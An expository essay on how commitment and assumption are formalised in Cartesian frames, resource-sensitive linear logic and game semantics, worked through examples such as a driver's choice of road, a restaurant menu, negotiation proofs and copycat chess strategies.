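Assumptions can also restore control, where an agent controls S if it can both ensure S and prevent it. Suppose we add a column to the four-row umbrella table for a meteor strike, which leads to the same world, m, whatever the agent does. The agent then controls nothing, because it can ensure S only if m is in S and can prevent S only if m is outside S. If we assume that m does not occur, the column disappears and the agent again controls whether it carries an umbrella.

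### A promise as a frame

The promise frame 1_S has a single option and one environment for each outcome in S. For S = {1, 5, 7} it looks like this:

| | first | second | third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Its agent has no power, but whatever happens will be in S. The unit 1 is the special case in which S is all of W, so that the promise excludes nothing. In the 2020 posts, Garrabrant proved that promise frames turn both operations into connectives:

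Commit^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊸ C

Assume^S(C) ≅ 1_S ⊗ C

For the first formula, let C = (A, E, ·). The options of 1_S ⊸ C are the morphisms from 1_S to C.

1. A morphism (g, h) from 1_S to C sends p to some option a of C, and sends each environment e of C back to an outcome h(e) in S.
2. The two lookups must agree. In 1_S, the entry in column h(e) is h(e) itself. In C, the entry for a and e is a·e. So h(e) = a·e for every e.
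3. The choice of a therefore fixes h, and a suitable h exists exactly when a·e is in S for every e. Each row of C that lies wholly in S gives one morphism, and the other rows give none.
4. The environments of 1_S ⊸ C are the pairs (p, e), one for each e in E, and the entry for our morphism and (p, e) is a·e.

The result has the rows that Commit^S keeps, with the columns and entries unchanged. In the driver's case, the third step removes the country road because h would have to map rain to 6, which is not in {1, 5, 7}.

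The argument above also gives the second formula. The options of 1_S ⊗ C are the pairs (p, a), one for each row a of C. Its environments are the morphisms from 1_S to C∗, which by that argument correspond to the rows of C∗ that lie wholly in S. These rows are the columns of C that lie wholly in S.

The formula for assuming makes sense as a statement about teams. The agent joins a powerless onlooker who has been promised S. The promise has to hold for the whole team, so the agent benefits too.

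The formula for committing, 1_S ⊸ C, is less intuitive. On the football reading, it is C with a hole for an onlooker who has been promised S. The agent can fit the onlooker in only by choosing an option that guarantees S, since any other option might break the promise.

Commitment can also be written using par. Since C ⊸ D is the same frame as C∗ ⅋ D, Commit^S(C) is the same frame as ⊥_S ⅋ C. Here ⊥_S, the dual of 1_S, has one environment and an option for each outcome in S, so its agent can pick any outcome in S. Par picks out the options of C's agent that stay within S, much as it picked out what two agents had in common in the voting example.

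### How promises combine

If we apply the formula for assuming to another promise frame, we get

1_S ⊗ 1_T ≅ 1_(S∩T).

Each column of 1_T is a single outcome in T, and Assume^S keeps those that are also in S.

The same law holds for commitments. Since ⊗ is associative and C ⊸ D ≅ (C ⊗ D∗)∗, we have

1_S ⊸ (1_T ⊸ C) ≅ (1_S ⊗ (1_T ⊗ C∗))∗ ≅ ((1_S ⊗ 1_T) ⊗ C∗)∗ ≅ 1_(S∩T) ⊸ C.

So committing to S and to T, in either order, amounts to committing to S∩T. If the driver first promises never to end up with a 6, she loses the country road. If she then promises never to end up with a 1, she also loses the seaside road, which leaves only the highway. Promising both at once has the same result. Repeating a promise changes nothing, because S∩S = S. In this respect promises differ from the dollars in the bakery, where two buy more than one.

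Transposing the table turns a commitment into an assumption:

(Commit^S(C))∗ ≅ Assume^S(C∗).

When Jack promises to vote for the party, he gives up the option of voting against it, and his frame loses that row. The dual of his frame, which belongs to the team of Kate and Luke, loses the matching column, so they have one less possibility to be uncertain about.

The same algebra appears in work unrelated to agents. *Tensor Topology* (Enrique Moliner, Heunen and Tull, 2018) takes any category with a tensor and studies certain parts of its unit, called subunits. Combining a subunit with itself gives the same subunit, and under mild conditions two subunits combine into a third, much as two regions of a space overlap in a third. In one family of examples, the subunits are the open regions of a space. If par replaces the tensor, the frames ⊥_S are subunits of ⊥, and Commit^S restricts a frame to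 S much as one restricts a function to part of its domain.

### What a promise about outcomes cannot express

Suppose the driver decides to take only the seaside road. As a choice of rows, this is Commit^B with B = {seaside}. But Commit^S cannot produce it for any S. Commit^S keeps the seaside road only if S contains 1, 5 and 7. Every entry in the highway row is a 5, so Commit^S then keeps the highway too.

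More generally, the smallest S that keeps all the rows in B is the set of entries in those rows, so Commit^S can keep only those rows if and only if every other row has at least one entry that appears in none of them. Assumptions have a similar limit. The driver can assume clouds with S = {5, 6}, but she cannot assume sun, because any S that contains the sunny column's 5, 6 and 7 also contains the whole cloudy column.

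Another operation, Commit^∖S, covers some of the missing cases. It keeps exactly the rows that Commit^S deletes, which are those with at least one entry outside S. With S = {5, 6}, it deletes the highway and the country road, leaving only the seaside road.

Commit^∖S is weaker than a promise to prevent S, because the agent promises only to leave the environment some way of avoiding S. With S = {5}, it keeps the seaside and country roads, whereas a driver who promised never to end up with a 5 would keep only the country road.

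For the driver, the two operations between them can produce all eight possible sets of rows. But each of the mining robot's two rows contains one "ore" and one "nothing", so no S distinguishes the two rows, and neither operation can express a promise to dig in shaft 1.

Commit^∖S also cannot have a formula like the one for Commit^S. For any frame X, a morphism from C to D yields morphisms from X ⊸ C to X ⊸ D and from X ⊗ C to X ⊗ D, but Commit^∖S doesn't preserve morphisms in this way. Suppose two drivers have only the seaside road, but the first faces all three kinds of weather and the second is sure of clouds. There is a morphism from the first driver's frame to the second's, because the second's has fewer columns. If S = {5}, the first driver keeps her option because rain would give her a 1, but the second loses hers because her only possible outcome is a 5. There is then no morphism,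 because the second frame has no option to which the first driver's can be sent. A guarantee still holds when some environments are removed, but a failure to guarantee something may not, so 1_S ⊸ C can express only guarantees.

One way around the limit is to describe outcomes in more detail. If each world also records which road the driver took, "seaside only" becomes a promise to end up in a world where she took the seaside road. With enough detail of this kind, Commit^S can pick out any set of rows. So whether a restriction counts as a promise about outcomes and whether two options are duplicates both depend on the choice of W.

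### Members of a team

Garrabrant and colleagues call a committed agent an additive subagent of the original agent, because adding back the missing options restores the original. C is an additive subagent of D if C's table is D's table with some rows removed, ignoring duplicate rows and columns.

A member of a team is a multiplicative subagent. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are three sets X, Y and Z, and a function that gives a world for each triple (x, y, z), such that

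C ≃ (X, Y × Z) and D ≃ (X × Y, Z),

where the function supplies the entries of both tables. To see Jack as a member of the team of Jack and Kate, let X be Jack's votes, Y Kate's and Z Luke's. Kate's vote belongs to the environment in Jack's frame and to the agent in the team's frame. Nothing else changes.

Transposing both tables shows that the same three sets also make Luke a member of the team of Kate and Luke. So the dual of team membership is again team membership, whereas the dual of a commitment is an assumption.

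The two kinds of subagent also differ in how many morphisms it takes to reach every column of the subagent's frame. For the driver who gives up the country road, one morphism to the original frame is enough. It sends each remaining road and each kind of weather to itself, so it reaches every column of the smaller table. A morphism from Jack's frame to the team's has to fix Kate's vote. If it fixes her vote in favour, it sends Jack's "for" to "both for" and his "against" to "only Kate for", and it reaches only the columns of Jack's frame where Kate votes for the party. Reaching the other columns takes a second morphism.

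C is a subagent of D if, for every environment e of C, there is a morphism from C to D whose backward function sends some environment of D to e. The morphism can be different for each e. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, which collects the definitions from Garrabrant's series, lists five equivalent definitions of an additive subagent, one of which is essentially that a single morphism works for every e.

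We can also start from the whole agent and split it. Externalizing divides an agent's options into groups and hands the choice of group to the environment. The agent keeps a plan that names one option from each group. If we group the four options of Jack and Kate's team by Kate's vote, the remaining agent has four plans:

| | Kate for, Luke against | Kate for, Luke for | Kate against, Luke against | Kate against, Luke for |
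|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack for** | JK | JKL | J | JL |
| **Jack against** | K | KL | nobody | L |
| **Jack votes as Kate does** | JK | JKL | nobody | L |
| **Jack votes against Kate** | K | KL | J | JL |

This differs slightly from Jack's original frame, because Jack can now make his vote depend on Kate's. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the split as a team of two players. Player 1 chooses a group of options, and Player 2 then picks an option from that group. A companion operation leaves the agent with the choice of group and moves Player 2's plan to the environment. In this example, Kate then has two options, and Jack can respond to her vote. Under either operation, the remaining agent is a multiplicative subagent of the team. Externalizing Kate's vote a second time changes nothing, because the agent no longer has any influence over it.

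Internalizing, the dual operation, moves a choice from the environment into the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call it the inverse of externalizing, but externalizing a choice and then internalizing it does not always restore the original frame. If we internalize Kate's vote in the table above, the agent controls both votes again, but Luke's vote can now depend on Kate's. The new frame has four environments instead of the two in the team's original frame.

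### The decomposition theorem

An agent can be a member of a team that has also made a commitment. Suppose the driver and a passenger choose the road together, and let D be their joint frame, which is the three-road table from before. They have agreed to take the seaside road if both of them want to, and the country road otherwise. We can write the agreement as a table M whose entries are options of D:

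| | passenger for the sea | passenger against |
|---|---|---|
| **driver for the sea** | seaside | country road |
| **driver against** | country road | country road |

To find the driver's own frame C, we look up the road in M and then look up the outcome in D. The environment now includes both the passenger and the weather. If the passenger is against the sea, the weather makes no difference, so those three columns merge into one:

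| | passenger for, rainy | passenger for, cloudy | passenger for, sunny | passenger against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **driver for the sea** | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| **driver against** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a subagent of D exactly when some table M produces C from D in this way. They then prove a decomposition theorem: C is a subagent of D if and only if C is a multiplicative subagent of some frame D′ that is an additive subagent of D. Every subagent is therefore a team member of a committed version of the larger agent.

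To prove the first direction, suppose M produces C from D.

1. Let D′ be D with only those rows that occur somewhere in M. This is a committed version of D. In the example, the couple have given up the highway.
2. Producing C never uses the deleted rows, so M produces the same frame C from D′.
3. Let X be the rows of M, Y the columns of M and Z the environments of D. For each triple (x, y, z), take the option that M gives for x and y, and look up its outcome in environment z. If X is the agent and Y × Z the environment, this table is C, up to duplicates.
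4. If instead X × Y is the agent and Z the environment, every row of the table is a row of D′. Every row of D′ also appears, because D′ contains only options that occur in M. After we merge duplicates, the table is D′, so C is a multiplicative subagent of D′.

The other direction holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. If one morphism reaches e from an environment f, and another reaches f from an environment k, their composition reaches e from k. For example, a personal assistant in a corporation's sales department is a subagent of the department, and so of the corporation.

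The theorem depends on being able to delete any rows, which the promise formula does not allow. The couple give up the highway but keep the seaside and country roads. Any S that keeps the seaside road contains 5, so it also keeps the highway. Therefore D′ is not 1_S ⊸ D for any S.

Garrabrant argues that we should think of commitment and team membership primarily as one concept, partly because a single short definition covers both. The theorem gives this some support by showing that the general concept contains only the two special cases and their combination. But the combined relation is a poor guide to which of two agents is larger. Suppose Alice and Bob are a team choosing between cake and pie. Alice is the leader, and she can either make the choice herself or leave it to Bob.

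| Alice | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **leave it to Bob** | cake | pie |

The team has two options, cake and pie, and a single environment. Alice is a member of the team, so she is a subagent of it. If Alice promises not to leave the choice to Bob, he no longer makes a difference, so the two columns merge and her frame becomes the team's frame. The team is therefore a committed version of Alice, and so a subagent of her, even though the two original frames are not equivalent.

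Neither Commit^S nor Commit^∖S can express Alice's promise. Any S that keeps both cake and pie also keeps the option of letting Bob choose, and Commit^∖S can delete that option only by deleting cake and pie as well.

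## The view that options are resources to be used up

On Garrabrant's reading, an agent commits itself by removing rows from its table. Linear logic began with a different picture, in which people lose options by using them up. A formula stands for something a person holds, and a proof is a transaction that turns it into something else. In the bakery, a person who spends the dollar on a coffee can no longer buy the bun.

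Girard argues for this view by comparing mathematics with shopping. A mathematician who uses A and "A implies B" to obtain B still has A afterwards. But if A is spending a dollar on a pack of cigarettes and B is getting the pack, the buyer loses the dollar and cannot spend it again. Girard calls this change a "reaction", a term from physics, and describes implication in real life as causal. The marker ! covers things that survive use, such as a proved lemma or, for practical purposes, a billionaire's fortune.

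Classical logic can rule out using the same resource twice, but only with extra conditions for each case. Porello and Troquard (2015), in *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic*, describe a screwdriver by the rule that a loose screw yields a tight one. In classical logic, this rule gives two tight screws from one loose screw, because nothing stops us from using the screw and the rule twice. We could add a condition that the screwdriver handles one screw at a time, but every other tool would need a similar condition. Porello and Troquard prefer to change the logic, which covers every tool at once.

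The same accounting applies to computer memory. In *The linear abstract machine*, Lafont (1988) used linear logic to design a way of running programs without a garbage collector, the component that looks for memory a program no longer needs. If a program uses every value exactly once, the machine can free each value's memory as soon as the program uses it.

We can also make precise what it means to hold a formula. Porello and Troquard use models whose points are bundles of resources. Roughly, a bundle supports a compound formula under these conditions:

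- It supports A ⊗ B if we can divide it into one part that supports A and another that supports B.
- It supports A & B if the whole bundle supports A and the whole bundle also supports B.
- It supports A ⊸ B if adding any bundle that supports A gives a bundle that supports B.

One dollar therefore supports coffee & bun but not coffee ⊗ bun.

### A menu in one formula

A restaurant menu uses most of the connectives at once. In the version in *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of course slides by Porello and Troquard, dinner costs 27 euros and has three parts:

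| On the menu | Formula | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ham with melon or figs, depending on the season | (ham ⊗ melon) ⊕ (ham ⊗ figs) | the restaurant |
| spaghetti or gnocchi | spaghetti & gnocchi | the diner |
| as much water as you like | !water | the diner |

The diner gets all three parts, so tensor joins them, and the whole menu has the form

27 euros ⊸ starter ⊗ pasta ⊗ !water.

Suppose a diner wants the starter, whichever it is, followed by spaghetti, with two glasses of water. The following proof shows that she can have this dinner.

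1. She pays. The payment uses up the 27 euros and leaves her with three separate assumptions, one for each part of the dinner.
2. She picks spaghetti. This step replaces spaghetti & gnocchi with spaghetti, and no rule brings the gnocchi back.
3. She copies !water by contraction and takes one glass from each copy.
4. The restaurant decides on the starter, so the proof splits into a branch for melon and a branch for figs. Each branch has to end in a dinner she wants.

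If she is allergic to figs and insists on melon, the figs branch fails and there is no proof.

The order of the steps can matter. Suppose she would like spaghetti after melon but gnocchi after figs. If we leave out the ham and the water, her goal is (melon ⊗ spaghetti) ⊕ (figs ⊗ gnocchi). She can prove it if she waits for the starter, then picks spaghetti on the melon branch and gnocchi on the figs branch. If she orders spaghetti first, the figs branch leaves her with figs and spaghetti, and she cannot complete the proof.

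Ordering early is a commitment in the everyday sense, since it rules out results she could have had. Logicians call a rule invertible if applying it never turns a provable goal into an unprovable one. The rule for using an assumption A ⊕ B is invertible, so splitting into branches at the start does no harm. The rule for using A & B is not invertible, so choosing between A and B too early can make a provable goal unprovable. On the resource reading, then, a commitment is a step in a proof, whereas on Garrabrant's reading it is a move from one frame to a smaller one.

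This difference lets the resource reading express some commitments that promises about outcomes could not. The driver with three roads could not single out the seaside road by promising to stay within a set of outcomes. If we write her choice as seaside & highway & country, linear logic proves both

(seaside & highway & country) ⊸ seaside

(seaside & highway & country) ⊸ (seaside & highway).

She can narrow her choice to any of the roads because the formula lists them by name. The formula doesn't record where each road leads in each kind of weather; a frame is used for that.

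The logic is stricter about leftovers. There is no proof that gives a diner only pasta and water, because the starter would be left unused. The slides describe the same problem for a seller, since someone who sells A ⊗ B needs a buyer who takes both. The restaurant could make the starter optional by offering starter & 1. Anyone may discard an assumption of 1, so choosing 1 amounts to declining the starter. A voucher that its owner may use once or let expire has the same form.

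### The same choice from two sides

Spaghetti & gnocchi looks like an "or", since the diner gets only one of them. It is nevertheless a conjunction, as Harland and Winikoff explain in *Agent Negotiation as Proof Search in Linear Logic* (2002), because the restaurant has to be able to supply both. Who picks depends on the connective and on the side of the counter:

| Formula | The person who receives it | The person who supplies it |
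|---|---|---|
| A & B | picks one | must be able to supply either |
| A ⊕ B | must be ready for either | picks one |
| A ⊗ B | must use both | must supply both |

An agent with a free choice between A and B either holds A & B or supplies A ⊕ B. A diner who picks her pasta holds spaghetti & gnocchi. The agent of a frame is on the supplier's side, so a supervisor who picks which robot to steer has the frame C ⊕ D.

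The pasta course is small enough to check as a table. Let "spaghetti" be the frame with one row, one column and the entry spaghetti, and let "gnocchi" be the corresponding frame for gnocchi. Their product is the restaurant's frame:

| Restaurant | diner orders spaghetti | diner orders gnocchi |
|---|---|---|
| **serve the order** | spaghetti | gnocchi |

The restaurant has one option, and the diner's order is part of its environment. Transposing the table gives the diner's frame:

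| Diner | restaurant serves the order |
|---|---|
| **order spaghetti** | spaghetti |
| **order gnocchi** | gnocchi |

By De Morgan's law, this second frame is spaghetti∗ ⊕ gnocchi∗, where we can read spaghetti∗ as a demand for spaghetti. The diner receives a choice of dishes, or equivalently supplies a choice of demands. If someone learns from menus that & means free choice, and then writes an agent's options as a product of frames, they will describe an agent that must accept whatever the environment picks.

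Two laws of linear logic describe what happens when somebody picks:

(A & B) ⊸ A

A ⊸ (A ⊕ B)

The first lets the holder of a choice take one of the items. The second lets a supplier who has only one item fulfil an offer of "one or the other, at my discretion", as a kitchen with only figs can still serve melon ⊕ figs. Each law is the dual of the other:

1. X ⊸ Y is the same formula as X∗ ⅋ Y. The order of the two sides of a par does not matter, so X ⊸ Y is also the same as Y∗ ⊸ X∗.
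2. Applying this to (A & B) ⊸ A gives A∗ ⊸ (A & B)∗.
3. By De Morgan's law, (A & B)∗ is A∗ ⊕ B∗, so we have A∗ ⊸ (A∗ ⊕ B∗).
4. A and B can be any formulas, so we can put A∗ for A and B∗ for B, which turns the formula into A ⊸ (A ⊕ B).

Running the steps backwards leads from the second law to the first.

Suppose the diner now orders spaghetti. By the first law, there is a morphism from the restaurant's frame to the same frame without its gnocchi column. The restaurant is better placed because it no longer has to be ready for gnocchi. The diner's frame loses its gnocchi row, and the morphism goes the other way, from the frame of the diner who has ordered to the frame of the diner who can still choose. There is no morphism in the opposite direction, because the diner who has ordered has no option that leads to gnocchi.

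The formula (A & B) ⊸ A, which looks like the natural way to express committing oneself, does so only when paired with the right frame. For the person who holds the menu, it describes giving up an option, but for the agent of the frame A & B, it describes ruling out an environment, which is an assumption rather than a commitment.

### Deals as proofs

Harland and Winikoff apply the resource reading to negotiation. They build on Michael Fisher's proposal to treat negotiation as theorem proving in classical logic, where the agents can reach an arrangement exactly when there is a proof. In the linear version, each agent's offer is an implication from what the agent requires to what it will supply. In an example taken from Fisher, agent A needs clothing and food.

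- A gives money in return for jewels.
- B gives food in return for money, and jewels in return for clothing.
- C gives clothing to anyone.
- D gives clothing and food in return for credit.

The agents can meet A's needs if this sequent has a proof:

!(jewels ⊸ money), !(money ⊸ food), !(clothing ⊸ jewels), !clothing, !(credit ⊸ (clothing ⊗ food)) ⊢ clothing ⊗ food

C gives clothing to both A and B, B gives jewels to A, A pays B the money, and B gives A the food. Each trade consumes what one side hands over. The offers are marked with !, so they remain available after use, and nobody has to take up D's offer.

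Without the markers, the quantities must match exactly. If we leave D out and make every other offer good for one trade, the sequent still has a proof when C has exactly two lots of clothing, one for A to keep and one for B to exchange. There is no proof with one lot, or with three, because one would be left over. If B instead wants two lots of clothing for the jewels, the offer becomes (clothing ⊗ clothing) ⊸ jewels.

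Harland and Winikoff stress that linear logic shows who makes each choice, which matters in procedures such as "I cut, you choose". In the table, "yes" means that the supply proves the requirement, and so meets it.

| | requires money | requires food & money | requires food ⊕ money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **supplies money** | yes | no | yes |
| **supplies food & money** | yes | yes | yes |
| **supplies food ⊕ money** | no | no | yes |

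An agent that needs money cannot rely on food ⊕ money, since the supplier may hand over food. Only a supplier who lets the recipient choose can satisfy all three requirements.

Auctions work in a similar way, as Porello and Troquard's slides explain. For each item, the seller holds a choice (&) of whom to give it to, and the proof establishes how much money the sale can raise. Suppose there is one painting, for which Ann bids 5 coins and Bea bids 7. The assumptions are:

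- painting
- (painting ⊸ Ann has it) & (painting ⊸ Bea has it)
- (Ann has it ⊸ 5 coins) & 1
- (Bea has it ⊸ 7 coins) & 1

Given one painting and two bids for it, we can derive 5 coins or we can derive 7 coins, and the unit 1 lets the losing bid lapse. We can't derive 12 coins, because selling the painting to one bidder uses up the chance to sell it to the other.

Harland and Winikoff don't discuss commitment, but the natural candidate for one in their account is an offer. A one-off offer such as money ⊸ food binds B to a single trade, and !(money ⊸ food) binds B to that trade permanently. But the proof assumes that B will deliver. It shows that a deal exists that would satisfy everyone, and doesn't cover what happens if B takes the money and keeps the food.

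### Plans that no agent could complete alone

In a chapter of *Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies II* (Leite, Omicini and colleagues, 2005), Peep Küngas and Mihhail Matskin study agents that find a deal step by step. Each agent has resources, goals and capabilities. A capability is an implication from what an action consumes to what it produces. In their example, a traveller wants to book a flight with an airline.

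| | Traveller | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| **has** | origin ⊗ destination | !website |
| **wants** | booking | nothing further |
| **can do** | origin ⊗ destination ⊸ schedule; website ⊸ password | password ⊸ secure channel; secure channel ⊗ schedule ⊸ booking |

Neither agent can produce a booking alone. An agent that cannot finish a proof does as much of it as it can and sends the rest to the other as an offer:

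1. The traveller uses the origin and destination to find a schedule. What remains is schedule ⊢ booking, and the traveller sends this to the airline.
2. The airline works backwards. A booking takes a secure channel and a schedule, and a secure channel takes a password. The airline replies with schedule ⊢ password ⊗ schedule.
3. The traveller can get the password once it has the website, so it replies with schedule ⊢ website ⊗ schedule.
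4. The airline has the website. Nothing is missing any more, and the steps together form a plan that both agents carry out.

Küngas and Matskin prove that this method is sound and complete for the part of linear logic they use, which has ⊗, ⊸ and a restricted use of !. This part has neither & nor ⊕, so no formula expresses a choice. The agents choose only by deciding which step to try next. Every step uses up its inputs, so a bad step can block the goal. The method therefore keeps all alternative derivations so that an agent can go back.

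During the search, an agent can consider many plans that spend the same resource in different ways. It commits itself only when it carries out one of them. A separate paper in the same volume, by Winikoff, Liu and Harland, deals with commitments between agents. It covers commitment machines, which describe an interaction in terms of what the participants have undertaken to do for each other.

The example also shows where the resource reading fits less well. Booking the flight consumes the schedule, because only the website is marked reusable with !, but a traveller doesn't forget a timetable by using it. Much of what software agents exchange is information, which they can easily copy, so a modeller has to decide case by case which items are used up.

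### Agents that bring things about

In negotiation and planning, formulas describe goods and actions, and the agents appear at most as labels. Porello and Troquard add the agents to the logic itself. They write E_i A for "agent i brings about A" and adapt the usual principles of such logics to resources:

- E_i A ⊸ A. Whatever an agent brings about is then there to use.
- E_i A ⊗ E_i B ⊸ E_i(A ⊗ B). An agent that brings about two things brings about the pair.
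- E_i A & E_i B ⊸ E_i(A & B). An agent that can choose which of two things to bring about can bring about a choice between them.
- If A is a theorem, E_i A leads to a contradiction. Nobody brings about what would hold anyway.

If two formulas are equivalent, bringing about one is equivalent to bringing about the other. But as in older logics of action, E_i doesn't carry over from a formula to its consequences, because someone who sets out to become rich does not thereby set out to become rich or unhealthy.

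This restriction separates an agent that supplies a choice from the one that makes it. The first principle and the law (A & B) ⊸ A together imply E_r(spaghetti & gnocchi) ⊸ spaghetti, so if a restaurant r brings about spaghetti & gnocchi, a diner can have spaghetti. But the axioms don't imply E_r(spaghetti), so although the restaurant offered the choice, it doesn't follow that the restaurant alone brought about the dish.

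Porello and Troquard mainly apply the logic to tools, which they treat as agents with a function. A screwdriver s turns a loose screw and a turning force into a tight screw, so with a person i who provides the force we have

screw, E_i(force), E_s(screw ⊗ force ⊸ tight screw) ⊢ tight screw.

The proof removes both E's by the first principle, combines the screw with the force, and applies the implication. With two screws and two people but only one screwdriver, there is no proof of two tight screws, because the first use consumes the tool's function. This result is correct if both people want to turn their screws at the same time, but a screwdriver can normally be used again.

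Allowing contraction for tools would fix this, but Porello and Troquard reject it because tools wear out. It would also make it harder to guarantee that a search for a proof ever ends. They propose a warranty instead. A screwdriver with a three-use warranty has the function

(one use) & (two uses) & (three uses),

where "two uses" turns two screws and two applications of force, one after the other, into two tight screws. Their own example has a warranty of 10,000 uses. They also describe a refurbishing tool that consumes some further resource and a screwdriver with 50 uses left, and returns one with 7,000.

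Under this kind of warranty, the owner chooses the number of uses once, in advance, and gives up the rest. Someone who chooses three uses out of 10,000 gets three tight screws but no formula for the other 9,997 uses. The warranty is therefore less like a meter than it looks, and choosing the number is another case where using & amounts to a commitment.

For frames, tensor joins two agents into a team, but Porello and Troquard use it to join two deeds. The position of E determines who has to do them. A rowboat needs one person on both oars, so its function requires E_i(left oar ⊗ right oar). A two-person saw requires E_i(pull) ⊗ E_j(pull), with i and j different. They also add an ordered version of tensor for cases such as a ladder that one person has to hold before another climbs it.

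The closest thing to a commitment in this logic is E_i(A ⊸ B), which means that agent i brings about the transformation of A into B. If a barista b brings about dollar ⊸ coffee, then a dollar yields a coffee, once. But E_i describes what an agent actually does. By the first principle, E_b(dollar ⊸ coffee) entails dollar ⊸ coffee, so E_b cannot express a promise that the barista might break.

E_i also does not describe what an agent could do. In a frame, any agent with at least one option ensures the set of all worlds, but under E_i no agent brings about a theorem. Porello and Troquard name the power of agents and coalitions as a subject for further work. *Individual Resource Games and Resource Redistributions* (2018) applies fragments of linear logic to games played over resources. Its framework accepts any sensible fragment of a resource-sensitive logic, so a modeller can choose one that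 suits the application, such as one that lets players leave resources unused.

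## The view that choices are moves in an exchange

On a menu, some choices belong to the diner and others to the restaurant, and a diner who orders before she hears what the starter is may miss a dinner she could have had. *A game semantics for linear logic* (Andreas Blass, 1992) uses this kind of turn-taking to define the meaning of the connectives. Each formula is a game between two sides, and a proof of it is a strategy that wins however the other side plays. A commitment is then a move that chooses one branch of the game, and no later move can reopen the other.

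### Formulas as games

The two sides are Player, who defends the formula, and Opponent, who attacks it. The rules fix who moves at each point and which moves are legal. A side loses if it has to move but can't. In a later paper, *Is game semantics necessary?*, Blass explains the connectives through a server (Player) that supplies data and a client (Opponent) that asks for it.

| Formula | How the game goes |
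|---|---|
| A & B | Opponent picks A or B, and they play only that game |
| A ⊕ B | Player picks A or B, and they play only that game |
| A ⊗ B | they play both games, and only Opponent may switch between them |
| A ⅋ B | they play both games, and only Player may switch between them |
| A∗ | they play A with the roles swapped |

Blass uses a nested formula to show how a conversation develops:

[(A & B) ⊕ (C & D)] & [(E & F) ⊕ (G & H)]

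The outermost connective is &, so the client moves first and picks, say, the right-hand bracket. The connective inside it is ⊕, so the server moves next and picks, say, E & F. The client then picks F. These three alternating choices have reduced eight possibilities to one.

The server of an implication A ⊸ B must supply B, but it is also a client of A. It may interact with A at any point while supplying B.

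When it is the client's turn in both halves of A ⊗ B, linear logic does not settle whether the client must move in both at once or may move in one and wait for the reply. Blass prefers the second rule, partly because it adds less to the logic and partly because the client can then see the server's answer in one game before committing in the other.

### Two boards and a copycat

Linear logic proves A∗ ⅋ A for every A, so Player needs a way to win this game without knowing what A is. Abramsky and Jagadeesan explain how in *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (2013, first issued as a technical report in 1992), using an example from Lafont and Streicher. An ordinary chess player faces two world champions on two boards, with black against Karpov and white against Kasparov. A screen keeps each champion from seeing the other's board.

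1. Karpov opens. The player makes the same move against Kasparov.
2. Kasparov replies. The player makes that reply against Karpov.
3. The player goes on copying until the games end.

The champions are in effect playing each other, so if one of them wins, the player has beaten the other, and one win is enough for ⅋. The strategy depends on the rule about switching. If the formula were A∗ ⊗ A, the player would have to answer Karpov on Karpov's board before seeing what Kasparov did. In a frame, the counterpart of the copycat is the morphism from A to A that sends every option and every environment to itself.

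If ⊕ replaces ⅋, giving A∗ ⊕ A, the player has to pick one board before anyone moves, so the copycat strategy is unavailable. The player can still win if A always ends after finitely many moves and has no draws. By a theorem of Gale and Stewart, one side of any such game has a winning strategy, so the player could analyse the whole game and pick that side. Linear logic doesn't prove A∗ ⊕ A, and Blass regards it as a defect if a definition of validity admits this formula. As a remedy, Blass considers requiring a strategy that works in the same way whatever A is. The copycat strategy meets this requirement, but analysing A to choose a side doesn't, because the choice depends on A.

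The two formulas differ only in when the player must commit. Both boards stay open with ⅋, and the player doesn't need to know the game. With ⊕, the player gives up one board at the start and needs to know a great deal about A to do so safely.

### What Abramsky and Jagadeesan repaired

Blass's 1992 games don't fit linear logic exactly. They make weakening valid, since a Player with an unwanted extra game can often avoid entering it. They also fail to make the combining of strategies associative. A strategy for A ⊸ B and a strategy for B ⊸ C can be combined by playing them against each other in B and hiding those moves, which leaves a strategy for A ⊸ C. When three strategies are combined in a row, the result should not depend on which pair is combined first, but Abramsky and Jagadeesan give an example, with games of at most two moves, where it does. One grouping yields a strategy that moves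 only in the first game, and the other yields a strategy that moves only in the last. Blass's games therefore don't form a category with strategies as morphisms.

Abramsky and Jagadeesan trace the trouble mainly to a special case in Blass's games, where Player makes both opening moves at once if due to open both halves of A ⊗ B. In the revised games, Opponent always starts and Player must answer in the half where Opponent has just moved, so Player is never due to move in both. Weakening fails too, because Opponent may open the unwanted game and leave Player without a reply.

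With these games they showed that proofs and strategies match exactly for the part of the logic built from ⊗, ⅋ and negation, plus a rule called mix, which allows two unrelated proofs to be combined into one. Each proof corresponds to one winning strategy that is uniform (it doesn't depend on which games the letters stand for) and history-free (Player's move depends only on Opponent's last move). Every such strategy comes from exactly one proof, ignoring differences in how the proof is written down. Under these conditions, as Blass remarks, Player can only copy moves from one subgame to another, so each proof corresponds to a pattern of copying.

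The theorem leaves out & and ⊕, as did the corresponding theorem for Chu spaces. History-free strategies are not enough for them, since Player may need to remember which branch somebody picked several moves ago. Blass found a further difficulty in the law

A ⊗ (B₁ ⊕ B₂) ≅ (A ⊗ B₁) ⊕ (A ⊗ B₂).

On the right, Player chooses between B₁ and B₂ before anything else, so Player must also choose first on the left. If both halves of a tensor begin with a choice by Player, applying the law twice shows that Player must make both choices before Opponent does anything. This is close to the special case that Abramsky and Jagadeesan removed. Their repair works well for games played side by side, but the connectives that express choice fit better with a rule closer to Blass's original.

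### The order of moves

In *Resource modalities in tensor logic*, Melliès and Tabareau conclude that researchers had been fitting games to the wrong logic. In their view, games are more basic than linear logic, and the mismatch comes from linear logic's law that negating a formula twice gives it back. They propose a weaker system, tensor logic, in which A implies ¬¬A but ¬¬A need not imply A. They compare its relation to linear logic with that of intuitionistic logic to classical logic.

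Their argument starts from the two ways tensor logic offers to get from ¬¬A ⊗ ¬¬B to ¬¬(A ⊗ B), one dealing with A first and the other with B first. In general the two ways differ. If we treat them as the same, the negated formulas form a model of linear logic. Linear logic therefore ignores a difference in order that a game played move by move would preserve. Games can still model linear logic. Melliès had already built a game model of the full propositional logic, but it required counting certain strategies as equal.

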